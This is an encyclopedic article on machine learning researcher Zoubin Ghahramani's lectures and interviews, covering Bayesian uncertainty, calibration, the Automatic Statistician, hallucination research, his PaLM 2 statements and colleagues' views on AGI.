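# Zoubin Ghahramani's public talks and interviews on AI progress, hype and responsibility

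## Who Ghahramani is and what record his public statements leave

Zoubin Ghahramani, born in Moscow in 1970, is a British-Iranian researcher in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. He holds a chair in information engineering at the University of Cambridge and is a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. He specializes in probabilistic machine learning, in which programs represent uncertainty as probabilities and update them as data arrive. During his career, much of machine learning moved to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers whose numerical weights a computer adjusts to fit data. The large language models behind today's chatbots are networks of this kind. Ghahramani has lectured since the 1990s, and since 2017 he has done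 so while holding senior posts at companies with a financial stake in AI, first Uber and then Google.

### Training, research and posts

Ghahramani studied computer science and cognitive science at the University of Pennsylvania and received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1995, according to the MIT Club of Northern California's *Zoubin Ghahramani PhD '95*. His thesis was about how the brain combines sensation and movement, as when a person judges where their hand is in the dark. This involves drawing conclusions from unreliable evidence, a problem he has continued to work on. He was then a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Toronto with Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, which gave him early experience with neural networks. In London he was a founding member of the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, and for more than ten years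 he also held a post at Carnegie Mellon University.

The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, elected Ghahramani a Fellow in 2015. The Royal Society's *Professor Zoubin Ghahramani FRS* credits him in particular with work on variational inference and Bayesian nonparametric models. Exact probability calculations in a large model would take far too long, so variational inference searches simpler distributions for the one closest to the exact answer. A nonparametric model has no fixed size and can take on more structure as more data come in. He also led the Automatic Statistician, a project to build a program that writes reports on trends in raw data. Google gave that project \$750,000 in 2013, seven years before it hired him.

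The university's profile of Ghahramani does not say when he took up his Cambridge chair. He became deputy director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in January 2016, according to the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Zoubin Ghahramani appointed Deputy Director of the new Leverhulme Centre* (2016). The group's *Cambridge MLG heavily involved with the new Alan Turing Institute* (2016), a notice dated 25 April, lists him as the university's liaison director at the Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. Later biographies call the same post "founding Cambridge Director".

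The University of Cambridge's *Professor Zoubin Ghahramani FRS* lists him as a co-founder of Geometric Intelligence, a start-up whose other founders included Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of deep learning. Uber bought the company in December 2016 and turned it into Uber AI Labs. Uber then made Ghahramani its Chief Scientist, in charge of the Labs and of machine learning strategy across the company. Birkbeck, University of London, dates the announcement to March 2017. Ghahramani took leave from Cambridge for the job, according to the University of Cambridge's *New role for Cambridge AI and machine learning expert*.

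His statement on the move fits his research. He wrote that Uber's opportunities "center around the real physical world, which is complex and difficult to predict." He called his probabilistic methods clearly useful for that, but added that the company had hired across a much wider range of approaches, including deep learning.

He announced his departure from Uber on 1 September 2020. Synced's *Ex-Uber AI Chief Scientist Zoubin Ghahramani Joins Google Brain Leadership Team* (2020) reported that within two weeks he had joined the leadership of Google Brain, then Google's deep learning research team, while keeping his academic position. Google Research's *Zoubin Ghahramani* describes him as the vice president leading Google Brain but gives no date for the promotion. That description is out of date because Google merged Brain with DeepMind in April 2023. In a note to staff, which Google DeepMind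 published, the combined laboratory's head, Demis Hassabis, said that Ghahramani would join the research leadership team and report to Koray Kavukcuoglu. So he is a senior research manager two steps below the laboratory's chief executive, and his remarks are not statements of company policy.

He kept working on his old subject at Google. In 2022 he and a large group of colleagues presented Plex, a study of how reliable large vision and language models are. They tested the models on 11 types of task across 36 datasets. To count as reliable, a model had to predict well, handle uncertainty, cope with data unlike its training data and adapt to new tasks.

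### The talks and interviews

Much of Ghahramani's public record is teaching. His Cambridge home page, *Zoubin Ghahramani*, lists tutorials and summer-school lectures from 1999 to 2013, some with video or slides, for people who wanted to learn the mathematics. His lectures of 2015 and 2017 continue in the same line and overlap heavily. *Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence*, his 2015 review for the journal Nature, describes probabilistic modelling as a framework for understanding what learning is. That sentence reappears almost word for word in the abstracts of his *Posner Lecture* at the machine learning conference NIPS and of *Probabilistic Machine Learning and AI* (2017), a talk at a Microsoft summer school. The repetition shows that he held the view steadily, but the three texts should not count as separate confirmations of it.

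A technical lecture is good evidence of what Ghahramani thinks about method, because he chose the subject and had to defend it to people who could follow the argument, but it reveals little about his views on topics he left out. If he spends an hour on Bayesian nonparametrics without mentioning artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, that doesn't show whether he expects it. The Royal Society's *Probabilistic Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the abstract for a prize lecture open to the public, is also weak evidence about topics it omits, although in it he did promise to discuss some of the "societal challenges and opportunities for AI".

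Transcripts need some care too. The University of Oxford (2017) put online a transcript of his Strachey Lecture, a termly event in computer science, in which the host introduces him as "Stephen Carbone" and the event is called a "strategy lecture". The general argument is still clear despite errors like these, but a striking phrase that appears only in such a transcript may not be his. Birkbeck's report of his 2018 lecture has clean quotations, but a member of the host institution chose them, and the report covers the rest of the lecture only as a list of topics.

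Little of what Ghahramani has said to outside interviewers survives in writing, which is a pity because they can ask questions he would not have raised himself. Robohub's *Talking Machines* (2015) is a short description of a podcast episode about the Automatic Statistician and nonparametric models. It also mentions a listener's question about how far ideas of human intelligence should guide the building of machines, but does not give the answer or say who answered. The Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Zoubin Ghahramani interviewed by BBC Radio on ‘Deep Learning’* consists of one undated line and a link.

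Then there are the occasions that an employer arranged. Uber's 2017 announcement doubled as a recruiting notice, and Ghahramani's statement in it praises the company's mission and closes by telling researchers and engineers that Uber is hiring. Uber later filmed him for a series in which staff explain how they apply science to the business, and Uber had him speak at the opening of its 2018 science symposium. O’Reilly, a technical publisher that ran industry conferences, billed him in 2018 to explain how Uber organises AI research, which is not an employer's event but comes close to one. (A second listing, O’Reilly's *The frontiers of machine learning and AI*, names his topics and nothing else.)

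Google DeepMind's podcast episode with him, for which Moon FM carries the show notes, belongs in this group. The company chose the guest and the host, the mathematician Hannah Fry, and released the result. Praise for Google's products there is weak evidence of what he would say elsewhere, but criticism of current models is stronger evidence, because he has no obvious reason to offer it on the programme of a firm that sells them unless he means it. The episode also runs to nearly 45 minutes on his speciality, which leaves room for detail that a press statement lacks.

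The least useful material is second-hand, such as Buteau's *Lessons from Zoubin Ghahramani*, which lists more than sixty polished maxims, none in quotation marks. Buteau credits each to a paper, a podcast or a web page. One is credited to Ghahramani's Google Research profile, which is a third-person biography followed by abstracts of papers, and others to Google DeepMind's work on protein folding and weather forecasting. These maxims may resemble his opinions, but they aren't evidence that he said anything like them.

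The dated record runs as follows. MIT Technology Review, which has had him as a conference speaker, offers only a biography.

| Date | Occasion | Audience | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2013 | Tutorials and summer schools | Researchers and students | Ghahramani's own list; video or slides for some |
| 26 March 2015 | *Talking Machines* podcast | Listeners curious about machine learning | Robohub's description of the episode |
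| 28 May 2015 | Review in Nature | Scientists in all fields | Ghahramani's text |
| 2015 | Posner Lecture, NIPS | Machine learning researchers | Ghahramani's abstract and a recording |
| 7 March 2017 | Strachey Lecture | University audience | University of Oxford transcript, with garbled names |
| March 2017 | Appointment at Uber | Public and possible recruits | His written statement, from Uber |
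| 2017 | Microsoft AI Summer School | Students and researchers | Ghahramani's abstract and a recording |
| 2018 | AI conference, New York | Industry | O’Reilly's session description |
| 12 June 2018 | Booth Memorial Lecture | University audience | Birkbeck's report, with quotations |
| 2018 | Uber Science Symposium | Academics and industry | A mention by Uber |
| 10 November 2021 | Milner Prize Lecture | Public, online | Royal Society abstract; the Society promised a recording |
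| 2024 and 2025 | Technology conferences | Business and technology | MIT Technology Review biography |
| 26 August 2026 | Google DeepMind podcast | General public | Recording; show notes and timecodes from Moon FM |

### Bayes' rule, calibration and model uncertainty

Nearly everything he says about machines rests on a piece of eighteenth-century mathematics by the English clergyman Thomas Bayes. "Bayes' Rule shows us how to update our beliefs about hypotheses", he told the Birkbeck audience. The probability one gives a hypothesis before seeing the data is the prior, and the probability after seeing them is the posterior. In symbols, for a hypothesis *H* and data *D*:

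P(*H* | *D*) = P(*D* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*D*)

The left side is the posterior. On the right, P(*H*) is the prior, P(*D* | *H*) is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(*D*) is how probable the data are overall, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

Suppose 1% of people have a medical condition, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy people. Of 10,000 people, 100 have the condition and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 without it, 891 also test positive. Only 90 of the 981 positive results are therefore correct, so a person who tests positive has about a 9% probability of having the condition, up from 1% before the test. The result depends heavily on that starting probability, called the prior. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the condition, a positive test would mean a probability of about 53%. Bayesian inference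 makes this dependence explicit, which its supporters consider honest and its critics consider a weakness, because somebody has to choose the prior. The updated probability, called the posterior, can then serve as the prior for the next piece of evidence.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements are right. A doctor who took the 90% detection rate for the patient's chance of being ill would be far too confident, and so poorly calibrated. Suppose a program gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 70 are right. If its confidence were justified, about 90 should be right, give or take three or so. Bad luck does not plausibly explain a shortfall of 20, so the program is overconfident. Calibration is separate from accuracy, because the program would have been well calibrated if it had given the same answers with 70% confidence. A well-calibrated forecaster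 is also not necessarily useful. One who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day may be perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

The source of the doubt also matters. Suppose an app predicts that a car journey will take 20 minutes. If the road has thousands of recorded journeys, most of the remaining doubt comes from the traffic lights and weather that day, and more records will not remove it. If the road opened last week, most of the doubt comes from the lack of records. This second kind, which comes from limited knowledge and which more data could reduce, is called model uncertainty. A program has to distinguish the two kinds to identify when collecting more data would help.

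An ordinary neural network finishes its training with a single value for each weight. Many other settings of the weights might have fitted the training data about as well, and would give different answers on an unfamiliar case. Bayesian inference would keep all those settings, each with its probability, and the spread of their answers would show the model uncertainty. This is hard to do for modern networks because they have millions or billions of weights. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, describes a new method by the computational scientists Peter Coveney and Wouter Edeling for estimating how doubt about a trained network's weights affects some of its predictions, without first finding out which weights matter most. Highfield is Coveney's co-author and views the work favourably, but he writes that nobody has yet shown the method can detect a chatbot's hallucinations, which are false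 statements made with full confidence.

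## The case for machines that represent their own uncertainty

Throughout the 2010s Ghahramani argued that a learning machine should keep many possible explanations of its data and weigh them against each other, instead of settling on one. His fullest spoken account is the Strachey Lecture of March 2017 (University of Oxford transcript), and his fullest written account is his 2015 Nature review.

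### Learning as averaging over models

The review describes learning as "inferring plausible models to explain observed data". Ghahramani told the Oxford audience that a model describes the data one could observe from a system. It has to make predictions, since otherwise nobody could find out that it was wrong. His example was a weather forecast, which is uncertain because the sensors are noisy, the model leaves out some effects, and nobody knows the right values for its parameters, or adjustable numbers. He wanted one language for all these kinds of uncertainty, and said that probability theory provides it, as calculus does for rates of change.

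The review gives two arguments for using probability rather than some other way of scoring doubt. The first derives the rules of probability from the Cox axioms, a list of demands that sensible degrees of belief should meet. The second uses betting. Suppose a program gives rain tomorrow a 60% chance and no rain also a 60% chance. It should then be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. If it buys both, it spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whatever the weather. Only beliefs that obey the rules of probability avoid this kind of guaranteed loss, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Both arguments are about consistency, but a consistent program can still be badly wrong about how often it rains. Bayesian methods give calibrated answers only when their assumptions are decent, a condition Ghahramani passes over rather quickly in the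 Oxford lecture.

Once each setting of the parameters has a posterior probability, prediction is a weighted average. Each setting makes its own forecast, and its posterior probability fixes how much that forecast counts:

P(new data | *D*) = ∫ P(new data | θ) × P(θ | *D*) dθ

Here *D* is the data so far and θ is the parameters. "You don't pick the best one or your favourite one", he told the audience.

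A coin example, which is not Ghahramani's own, shows the difference. Suppose a coin lands heads three times in three tosses. The best-fitting bias is a 100% chance of heads, so anyone who keeps only the best fit predicts heads with certainty. Someone who averages over the possible biases might start with a uniform prior, which treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After three heads, the posterior density of a bias θ is 4θ³, which favours high values but doesn't rule out a fair coin. The predicted chance of heads is the average of θ under this density, ∫₀¹ θ × 4θ³ dθ = 4/5. After 300 heads in 300 tosses, the same calculation gives 301/302, or about 99.7%, while the best fit still gives 100%.

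Ghahramani's review addresses the sceptic's objection that averaging isn't worth the trouble because, with enough data, it hardly changes the answer. He grants that for a model of fixed size the posterior normally shrinks towards a single point as data accumulate, but replies that nonparametric models, which grow with the data, always have more to learn. The Robohub notes on his 2015 podcast interview mention one such model, the Indian Buffet Process, which can sort people into overlapping communities without anyone fixing the number of communities beforehand. His other answer, which I think most statisticians would consider the better one, is that many large data sets are really large collections of small ones. A hospital, for example, may hold millions of records but very little information about a given patient.

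### The price of flexibility

Averaging also gives a way to choose between models. In the Oxford lecture, Ghahramani imagined himself as a biologist in dispute with a colleague whose model has 17 free parameters to his three. If she can tune all 17 after seeing the data, her model will fit the data better than his, whether or not she is right. He ruled that out as "not the game". Each of them should instead calculate the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data under the model, averaged over all the parameter values the model allowed before the data were seen.

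Suppose the same coin lands heads, heads, tails, in that order. A model in which the coin is fair gives this sequence a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. A more flexible model allows any probability of heads, θ, again with a uniform prior, and its marginal likelihood is ∫₀¹ θ²(1 − θ) dθ = 1/12. The comparison therefore favors the fair-coin model by three to two. Yet if θ were set after the tosses to the value that fits them best, 2/3, the flexible model would give the sequence a probability of 4/27, which is higher than 1/8.

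The flexible model loses because it puts more probability on sequences that did not occur. Of the eight possible sequences of three tosses, it gives 1/4 each to three heads and three tails, which leaves only 1/12 for each of the six mixed sequences. Had the coin come up heads three times, the flexible model would have won by two to one. Statisticians call this preference for the simpler model Bayesian Occam's razor, and nobody has to add it by hand.

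The result depends on the prior. A person who expected only slight biases would have given the flexible model a prior concentrated around one half, and its score would have been close to 1/8. Ghahramani began to recommend the method as an objective way to settle scientific disputes, then corrected himself, saying, "Well, actually, it's subjective".

### The Automatic Statistician

"I like stuff that's automated", Ghahramani said at Oxford. He found it ironic that a field devoted to learning from data still paid so many researchers and engineers to tweak its systems by hand. With the Automatic Statistician, he tried to have a program choose the model. In *Research in Focus*, Ghahramani (2013) told a Microsoft audience that the field was "on the path toward building a truly automated statistician".

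Within a year, *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models* (Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues, including Ghahramani, 2014) presented a working version, a program that models series of measurements over time. The program builds its models by adding and multiplying five components: random noise, a constant, a straight line, a smooth curve and a repeating pattern. It can also switch a pattern on or off at some date. At each step it tries a set of changes to its current model and keeps the one with the best score. The score rises with the marginal likelihood and falls with every extra parameter.

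One test of the Automatic Statistician used yearly figures for the sun's output from 1610 to 2011. The program found eight components, and the first four explained 92.3% of the variation. One was a cycle of 10.8 years, which astronomers call the solar cycle. Another was a flat stretch from 1643 to 1716, which corresponds to the Maunder minimum, a period from 1645 to 1715 when sunspots were extremely rare. Eureqa, a program that searches for equations, captured neither in its formula for the same data. Across 13 data sets, the Automatic Statistician matched or beat the existing methods at predicting beyond the end of the series.

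The system then wrote a report in English. Each building block has a stock phrase, so a repeating pattern multiplied by a straight line becomes a periodic function "with linearly varying amplitude". The prose is stiff, but it can only describe patterns that are in the model, whereas a chatbot summarizing a spreadsheet may describe patterns that aren't in the data. Ghahramani called the system "the opposite of a black box".

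Even this showpiece program averages only over the curves that a model allows. It fits the model's few remaining parameters, such as the length of a cycle, to their single best values. If full averaging was too much trouble with 400 data points, it would also be difficult with a large neural network.

In his March 2015 talk *The Automatic Statistician*, Ghahramani (2015) listed what was still hard: trading accuracy against readability, checking the models, and explaining statistical ideas to numerate readers who are not statisticians. Two years later, in *The Automatic Statiscian*, Ghahramani (2017) admitted that "progress has been slow", although the team had rewritten the code and extended it to sorting and grouping data. At Oxford he promised a release in a couple of months and conceded that he kept saying so. The project showed that a program can find and explain real structure in a few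 hundred numbers, but it gave no reason to think that the same method would work on photographs or ordinary text.

### Six limits of deep learning, then and now

Ghahramani opened the Oxford lecture with several minutes of praise for deep learning, then listed its limits on one slide. In the transcript, he describes neural networks as "very data hungry" and "very compute intensive to train and deploy". He says they are poor at representing uncertainty, are easily fooled by adversarial examples (inputs designed to mislead them), and are "finicky to optimise". They are also black boxes that people can neither interpret nor readily trust. He immediately added that researchers were working on all of these problems.

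The need for data has eased in one respect, because a trained language model can pick up a simple new task from a few examples in its instructions. But the need remains for isolated facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, proves a lower bound on errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. This is Ghahramani's point about large collections of small data sets, applied to a setting he didn't have in mind.

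Large neural networks need much more computing than they did in 2015. Ghahramani's example of a large network that year was a translation system with 384 million parameters, whereas Highfield writes of networks with trillions of weights. Many models now also use extra computing to reason before they answer, and developers continue to build them despite the expense.

The evidence on adversarial examples is indirect. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated runs and variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers,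 and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. These are not typical easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of five models had got wrong. But nobody was attacking the models, and a system that fails on a harmless variation will probably not do better against a hostile one.

The complaint about optimisation has held up worst, at least for networks of modest size. Edeling and Coveney (2026) trained a test network with a standard optimiser and covered the training in only a couple of sentences in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, the preprint behind the method that Highfield described. Their only warnings about training concern one of the Bayesian alternatives, which can need special training schedules to balance its two goals.

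Neural networks are still opaque. Edeling and Coveney write that no weight in a network has a physical interpretation, though they could measure which weights matter. In a network with about a million weights, the 1,000 most sensitive accounted for roughly 95% of the total sensitivity. This narrows down where to look but doesn't explain what those weights do.

### Scaling, calibration and hallucination

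The limit Ghahramani cared about most was uncertainty. If a car's software puts the chance of a pedestrian ahead at 0.1, he said, "I want that to mean 10%". He could accept a system that made mistakes, but not one that made them with great confidence, because nobody would know when to trust it.

One objection is that the field prospered without taking his advice. In the 2015 review he expected "substantial advances" from the probabilistic framework over the coming decade, but the largest advances came from scaling ordinary networks, which have one value per weight. By November 2026 Kelly and colleagues could point to gold-medal performance at the world finals of a programming contest and to computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes equations and the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Full Bayesian inference over a network's weights remains computationally infeasible, according to Edeling and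 Coveney. Ghahramani acknowledged in the review that the sums involved are generally too hard to do exactly, and he set aside problems with abundant data, including predicting words in text. Predicting words in text led to the most capable systems there are, and on that point he was wrong about where to look.

It is more awkward for Ghahramani that ordinary training already produces a fair amount of calibration. Kalai and colleagues explain that the first stage of training penalises a language model whenever it gives low probability to the text that actually comes next. If the model gave all its favoured statements too much probability, lowering them all slightly would reduce the penalty, so training would already have done that. Their theorem covers only one confidence threshold, which is a weak form of calibration. They also reprint a 2023 chart for GPT-4, now an old model, whose confidence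 on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after the first stage, without any averaging over weights.

The same chart also supports Ghahramani's case, because the match was worse after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. Calibration alone also does not prevent false statements. A model with no information about somebody's birthday may correctly spread its probability over the whole year, but if it has to give a single date, that date will almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

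"Why Language Models Hallucinate" blames the way benchmarks are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, an error loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure can then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering and should abstain, while one that is 95% sure can expect half a point. This is the same use of calibrated probabilities that Ghahramani had been teaching. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a proof and a count of scoring rules, and the paper doesn't test whether a model retrained under the new rules hallucinates less. The explanation is also a little convenient for OpenAI, because it blames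 benchmarks when the company itself decides what to reward in training.

Some researchers try to train better reasoning about uncertainty directly. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) draws on probabilistic programs, a tool that Ghahramani promoted at Oxford. These programs simulate data, and a computer can run them in reverse to infer what produced the data it observes. The 2026 paper cites a Nature Communications article by Linlu Qiu and colleagues, "Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models".

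Edeling and Coveney represent uncertainty in the weights of an already trained network by letting them vary only along the few directions that most affect its fit to the data. In one test, a network with about a million weights predicted the strength of concrete from eight facts about the mixture. They added directions until the network's 90% intervals covered 90% of the held-out samples, which took three directions. Because they used those same samples to choose the number of directions, the coverage is less impressive than it seems. They also had to depart from the standard Bayesian rule by stopping the influence of the data from growing with the number of samples. Under the standard rule, the intervals covered only about 60% even with 50 directions.

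Their other large test used a network closer to a chatbot, which generates molecules as strings of characters, one character at a time. It has 1.6 million weights, making it about 240 times smaller than the translation system in Ghahramani's review. With its weights fixed, 8,692 of 10,000 strings were valid molecules. When the weights were uncertain along three directions, the number fell to 4,435 under the modified rule but barely changed under the standard one. Edeling and Coveney present this as a test of sensitivity. They had not expected better predictions, since the network was already reasonably calibrated. They see more promise in language models adapted to a new task by training a small set of added weights, which often leaves the models overconfident. An existing method, Laplace-LoRA, puts probabilities on only those added weights and improves the adapted model's calibration.

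## What he has said about large language models, AGI and hype

Ghahramani listed the limits of deep learning at Oxford in March 2017, shortly before he joined Uber and before today's chatbots existed. In 2022, at Google Brain, he was still publishing on how reliable large models are. ChatGPT came out that November, and the reporters Grant and Metz wrote that its release led Google's management to declare a "code red". Part of Google's response was PaLM 2, a large language model that it put into more than 25 products and features, including its chatbot Bard. Ghahramani signed the announcement, Google's *Introducing PaLM 2* (10 May 2023), and briefed reporters beforehand.

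### How capable the models are

In the announcement, Ghahramani wrote that PaLM 2 was better than earlier models at logic, common sense reasoning and mathematics. He put this down to training data that included scientific papers and web pages with mathematical expressions. He attributed its grasp of idioms, poems and riddles to training on text in more than 100 languages. He said a version trained on medical knowledge was the first large language model to perform at "expert" level on questions like those in the US medical licensing exam. According to VentureBeat's *Google opens up about PaLM 2, its new generative AI LLM* (2023), he told the briefing that the model could repair code and write its documentation in whatever language the programmer needed.

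Reporters had to take most of this on trust. The technology site TechCrunch said that Google had given few technical details and no chance to test the model. An exam score also doesn't show whether a model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, which is what Ghahramani had cared about most at Oxford. If a medical model answers 85% of questions correctly but sounds equally sure every time, a doctor who relies on it will go wrong in about one case in seven, with no way of telling which.

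Ghahramani mentioned neither hallucination nor uncertainty in the announcement, but he did discuss false statements with a reporter, according to The Verge's *Google announces PaLM 2 AI language model, already powering 25 Google services*. He called PaLM 2 an improvement in the sense that Google was putting "a huge amount of effort" into its scores for groundedness (whether a source supports the answer) and attribution (whether the answer identifies the source), but said the field "still has a ways to go". The Verge reports no figure from him showing whether that effort raised the scores.

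This also differed from the remedy he had taught. At Oxford he wanted calibration, where a stated 10% chance means 10%. A chatbot that faithfully repeats a mistaken web page is grounded but wrong. If it guesses a stranger's birthday and adds that the guess has one chance in 365 of being right, it is well calibrated even though it has no source. A company can therefore make a chatbot much more grounded without giving users a better idea of when to doubt its answers.

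In both years he acknowledged that these systems make things up or are too sure of themselves. He volunteered the point in a lecture in 2017 and conceded it in an interview in 2023 while launching a product. The difference reflects his role, and it would be a stretch to call it a change of mind.

### Whether scaling is enough

At Oxford, Ghahramani had treated neural networks' need for large amounts of data and computing power as a defect. In the PaLM 2 announcement he wrote that "so much is possible as you scale up neural networks" and that larger models had shown "surprising and delightful capabilities". But he then added that Google had learned "it's not as simple as 'bigger is better'", and that good models also required "research creativity".

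Some of the surprise may come from the way researchers score the models. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. A model that is right 70% of the time at each step will complete the task about 3% of the time, and a larger model that is right 90% of the time at each step will complete it about 35% of the time. The ability seems to appear suddenly although the underlying improvement was gradual, but the jump from 3% to 35% is still real for the person using the model.

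Ghahramani was blunter at the press briefing. "The larger is not always better", he said, according to TechCrunch, and he didn't consider the number of parameters a useful guide to what a model can do. This is easy to misread as a rejection of scaling. Parameters are only one of the things that developers scale, along with data and computing power, and the arithmetic shows why they should not grow alone. As a rule of thumb, training a network takes about

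6 × *N* × *D*

operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. With a fixed computing budget, a model half the size can therefore learn from twice as much text. It will also cost about half as much to run, because each token of output takes roughly two operations per parameter. If developers have been building models that are too large for their training data, a smaller one can be both better and cheaper.

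That fits Ghahramani's explanation at the briefing, where he attributed PaLM 2's performance and efficiency to computing power, "optimal scaling", a better mixture of data and changes to the architecture, VentureBeat reported. Most of these are ways of scaling more carefully. PaLM 2 also came in four sizes, the smallest light enough to run on a phone, and The Verge observed that smaller versions of a language model are inevitably less capable than larger ones. Size is a poor basis for comparing models built differently, though it still matters among models built in the same way.

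The argument was also convenient, because Ghahramani declined to tell VentureBeat how many parameters PaLM 2 had, although Google had advertised the first PaLM's 540 billion in 2022. He proposed instead that users should judge whether the models are useful. This is a sensible test for a tool that drafts emails but a weak one for a tool that answers medical questions, since users will not penalise a confident error that they cannot recognise. In 2017, Ghahramani would probably have raised that objection himself.

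The closest these statements come to a change of view on scaling is between 2015, when Ghahramani expected substantial advances from probabilistic methods, and 2023, when he acknowledged how much ordinary networks had gained from size. But his 2017 complaint and his 2023 praise are compatible, because a method can be resource-intensive and still work. In the announcement he was also writing as "we", for Google. He did not write that scaling alone would be enough, or that it would stop producing gains.

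### The Google DeepMind podcast of August 2026

Ghahramani returned to his own subject in *The mathematics of AI uncertainty*, an episode that Google DeepMind (2026) released on 26 August. In the show notes, the producers complain that an AI system will usually answer with "unwavering authority", even when it is wrong. They describe self-doubt as a human trait that today's AI seems to lack, and ask whether better handling of uncertainty could be "one of the missing pieces". The notes do not include Ghahramani's answers.

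The timecodes show how Hannah Fry, the host, and Ghahramani divided their 44 minutes and 40 seconds. They spend a little over ten minutes each on Bayesian thinking in AI and uncertainty in the real world. The opening part on the role of uncertainty runs for nearly seven minutes, and the history for six and a half. The difference between correctness and confidence takes up about two minutes, which is short given how much of his argument depends on it. The last eight minutes cover future research and AGI.

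The introduction leaves open whether "missing self-doubt" is a fault in a language model's probabilities or only in its wording. A model can have fairly well-calibrated probabilities after its first stage of training, as the 2023 results for GPT-4 showed, and still write every sentence in the same assured tone. In that case, developers could reward models for expressing doubt. If the probabilities are themselves wrong, as often happens on material unlike the training data, more tentative wording will not help, and the case for Ghahramani's deeper remedy is stronger.

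Weather, which Ghahramani used as an example at Oxford, is unusually good for checking a machine's confidence because every forecast can soon be compared with the actual weather. Two weeks after his episode, the series covered weather forecasting, including four minutes on probabilistic forecasts. Many answers from chatbots are never checked this way, and predictions about AGI can be checked only once, if at all.

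The episode is weak evidence that his emphasis has stayed the same, because a company that invites its best-known specialist in uncertainty will naturally ask him about uncertainty. A workshop programme provides a little more evidence. The Newton Gateway to Mathematics, part of the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, held the workshop for researchers in probabilistic AI. Ghahramani had the longest slot, 40 minutes, for "A discussion on Probabilistic AI, Large Models, and AI in Industry". The programme is undated but lists him under Google DeepMind, so the workshop took place after the merger of April 2023. Another speaker, James Hensman of Microsoft Research, offered a probabilistic view of the residual stream, the running signal to which each layer of a language model adds its contribution. So people in Ghahramani's field were applying their methods to the models that had overtaken them.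 The programme contains only titles, though, and doesn't record what Ghahramani said.

### What AGI means and when it might come

Ghahramani's colleagues have been much more explicit about AGI. In McDowell (2026), written for Stanford's business school, Demis Hassabis recalls the plan he pitched to investors in 2010: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." He now thinks its broad arcs have gone "unbelievably well". His public estimates for AGI have centred on about 2030. He has proposed testing for it by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hardly any human could pass this test, so a machine might do most office work for years and still fail it.

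Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, prefers to describe AGI on a scale. In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, a Google DeepMind episode from December 2025, he described levels from minimal to full AGI and gave a timeline for each. He has long put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at about 50%. His date is earlier than Hassabis's, but it is for the lowest level on his scale, so the two may not disagree. Legg's forecast has the form that Ghahramani has always asked for, a probability attached to a testable claim, although one outcome will not show whether 50% was the right number.

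Michael I. Jordan, a professor at Berkeley and the French institute Inria, objects to the whole framing. Ghahramani was his student, as the host mentions in the University of Oxford transcript. In a May 2026 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, *Intelligence is collective, not artificial*, Jordan called AGI "a PR term" that distorts research and confuses young people. He said AI researchers often have no clear goal beyond copying human intelligence, making it more powerful and expecting it to solve our problems. He didn't name Hassabis there, but this is a fair, if unkind, description of the two-step plan.

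Jordan's alternative starts from the claim that much of human intelligence is social. People pool their opinions, cultures preserve the results, and whether an action is smart depends on what everyone else is doing. The other party to a deal may want to cooperate or to take advantage, which economists model with game theory. Jordan would therefore study whole systems, such as health care, transport and finance, with a language model as one component, and ask what each participant wants and who gets paid. He also complained that companies take data from the internet and return nothing of value to the people who produced it.

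Knowing when AGI arrives would not settle this dispute. If a machine passed the 1911 test in 2030, Hassabis would have been right about the timing, but Jordan could still reply that nobody had decided what the machine was for. Jordan also doubted that many people would want an assistant whispering to them all day, and predicted that "they'll turn the damn thing off". The popularity of chatbots is already evidence against this prediction.

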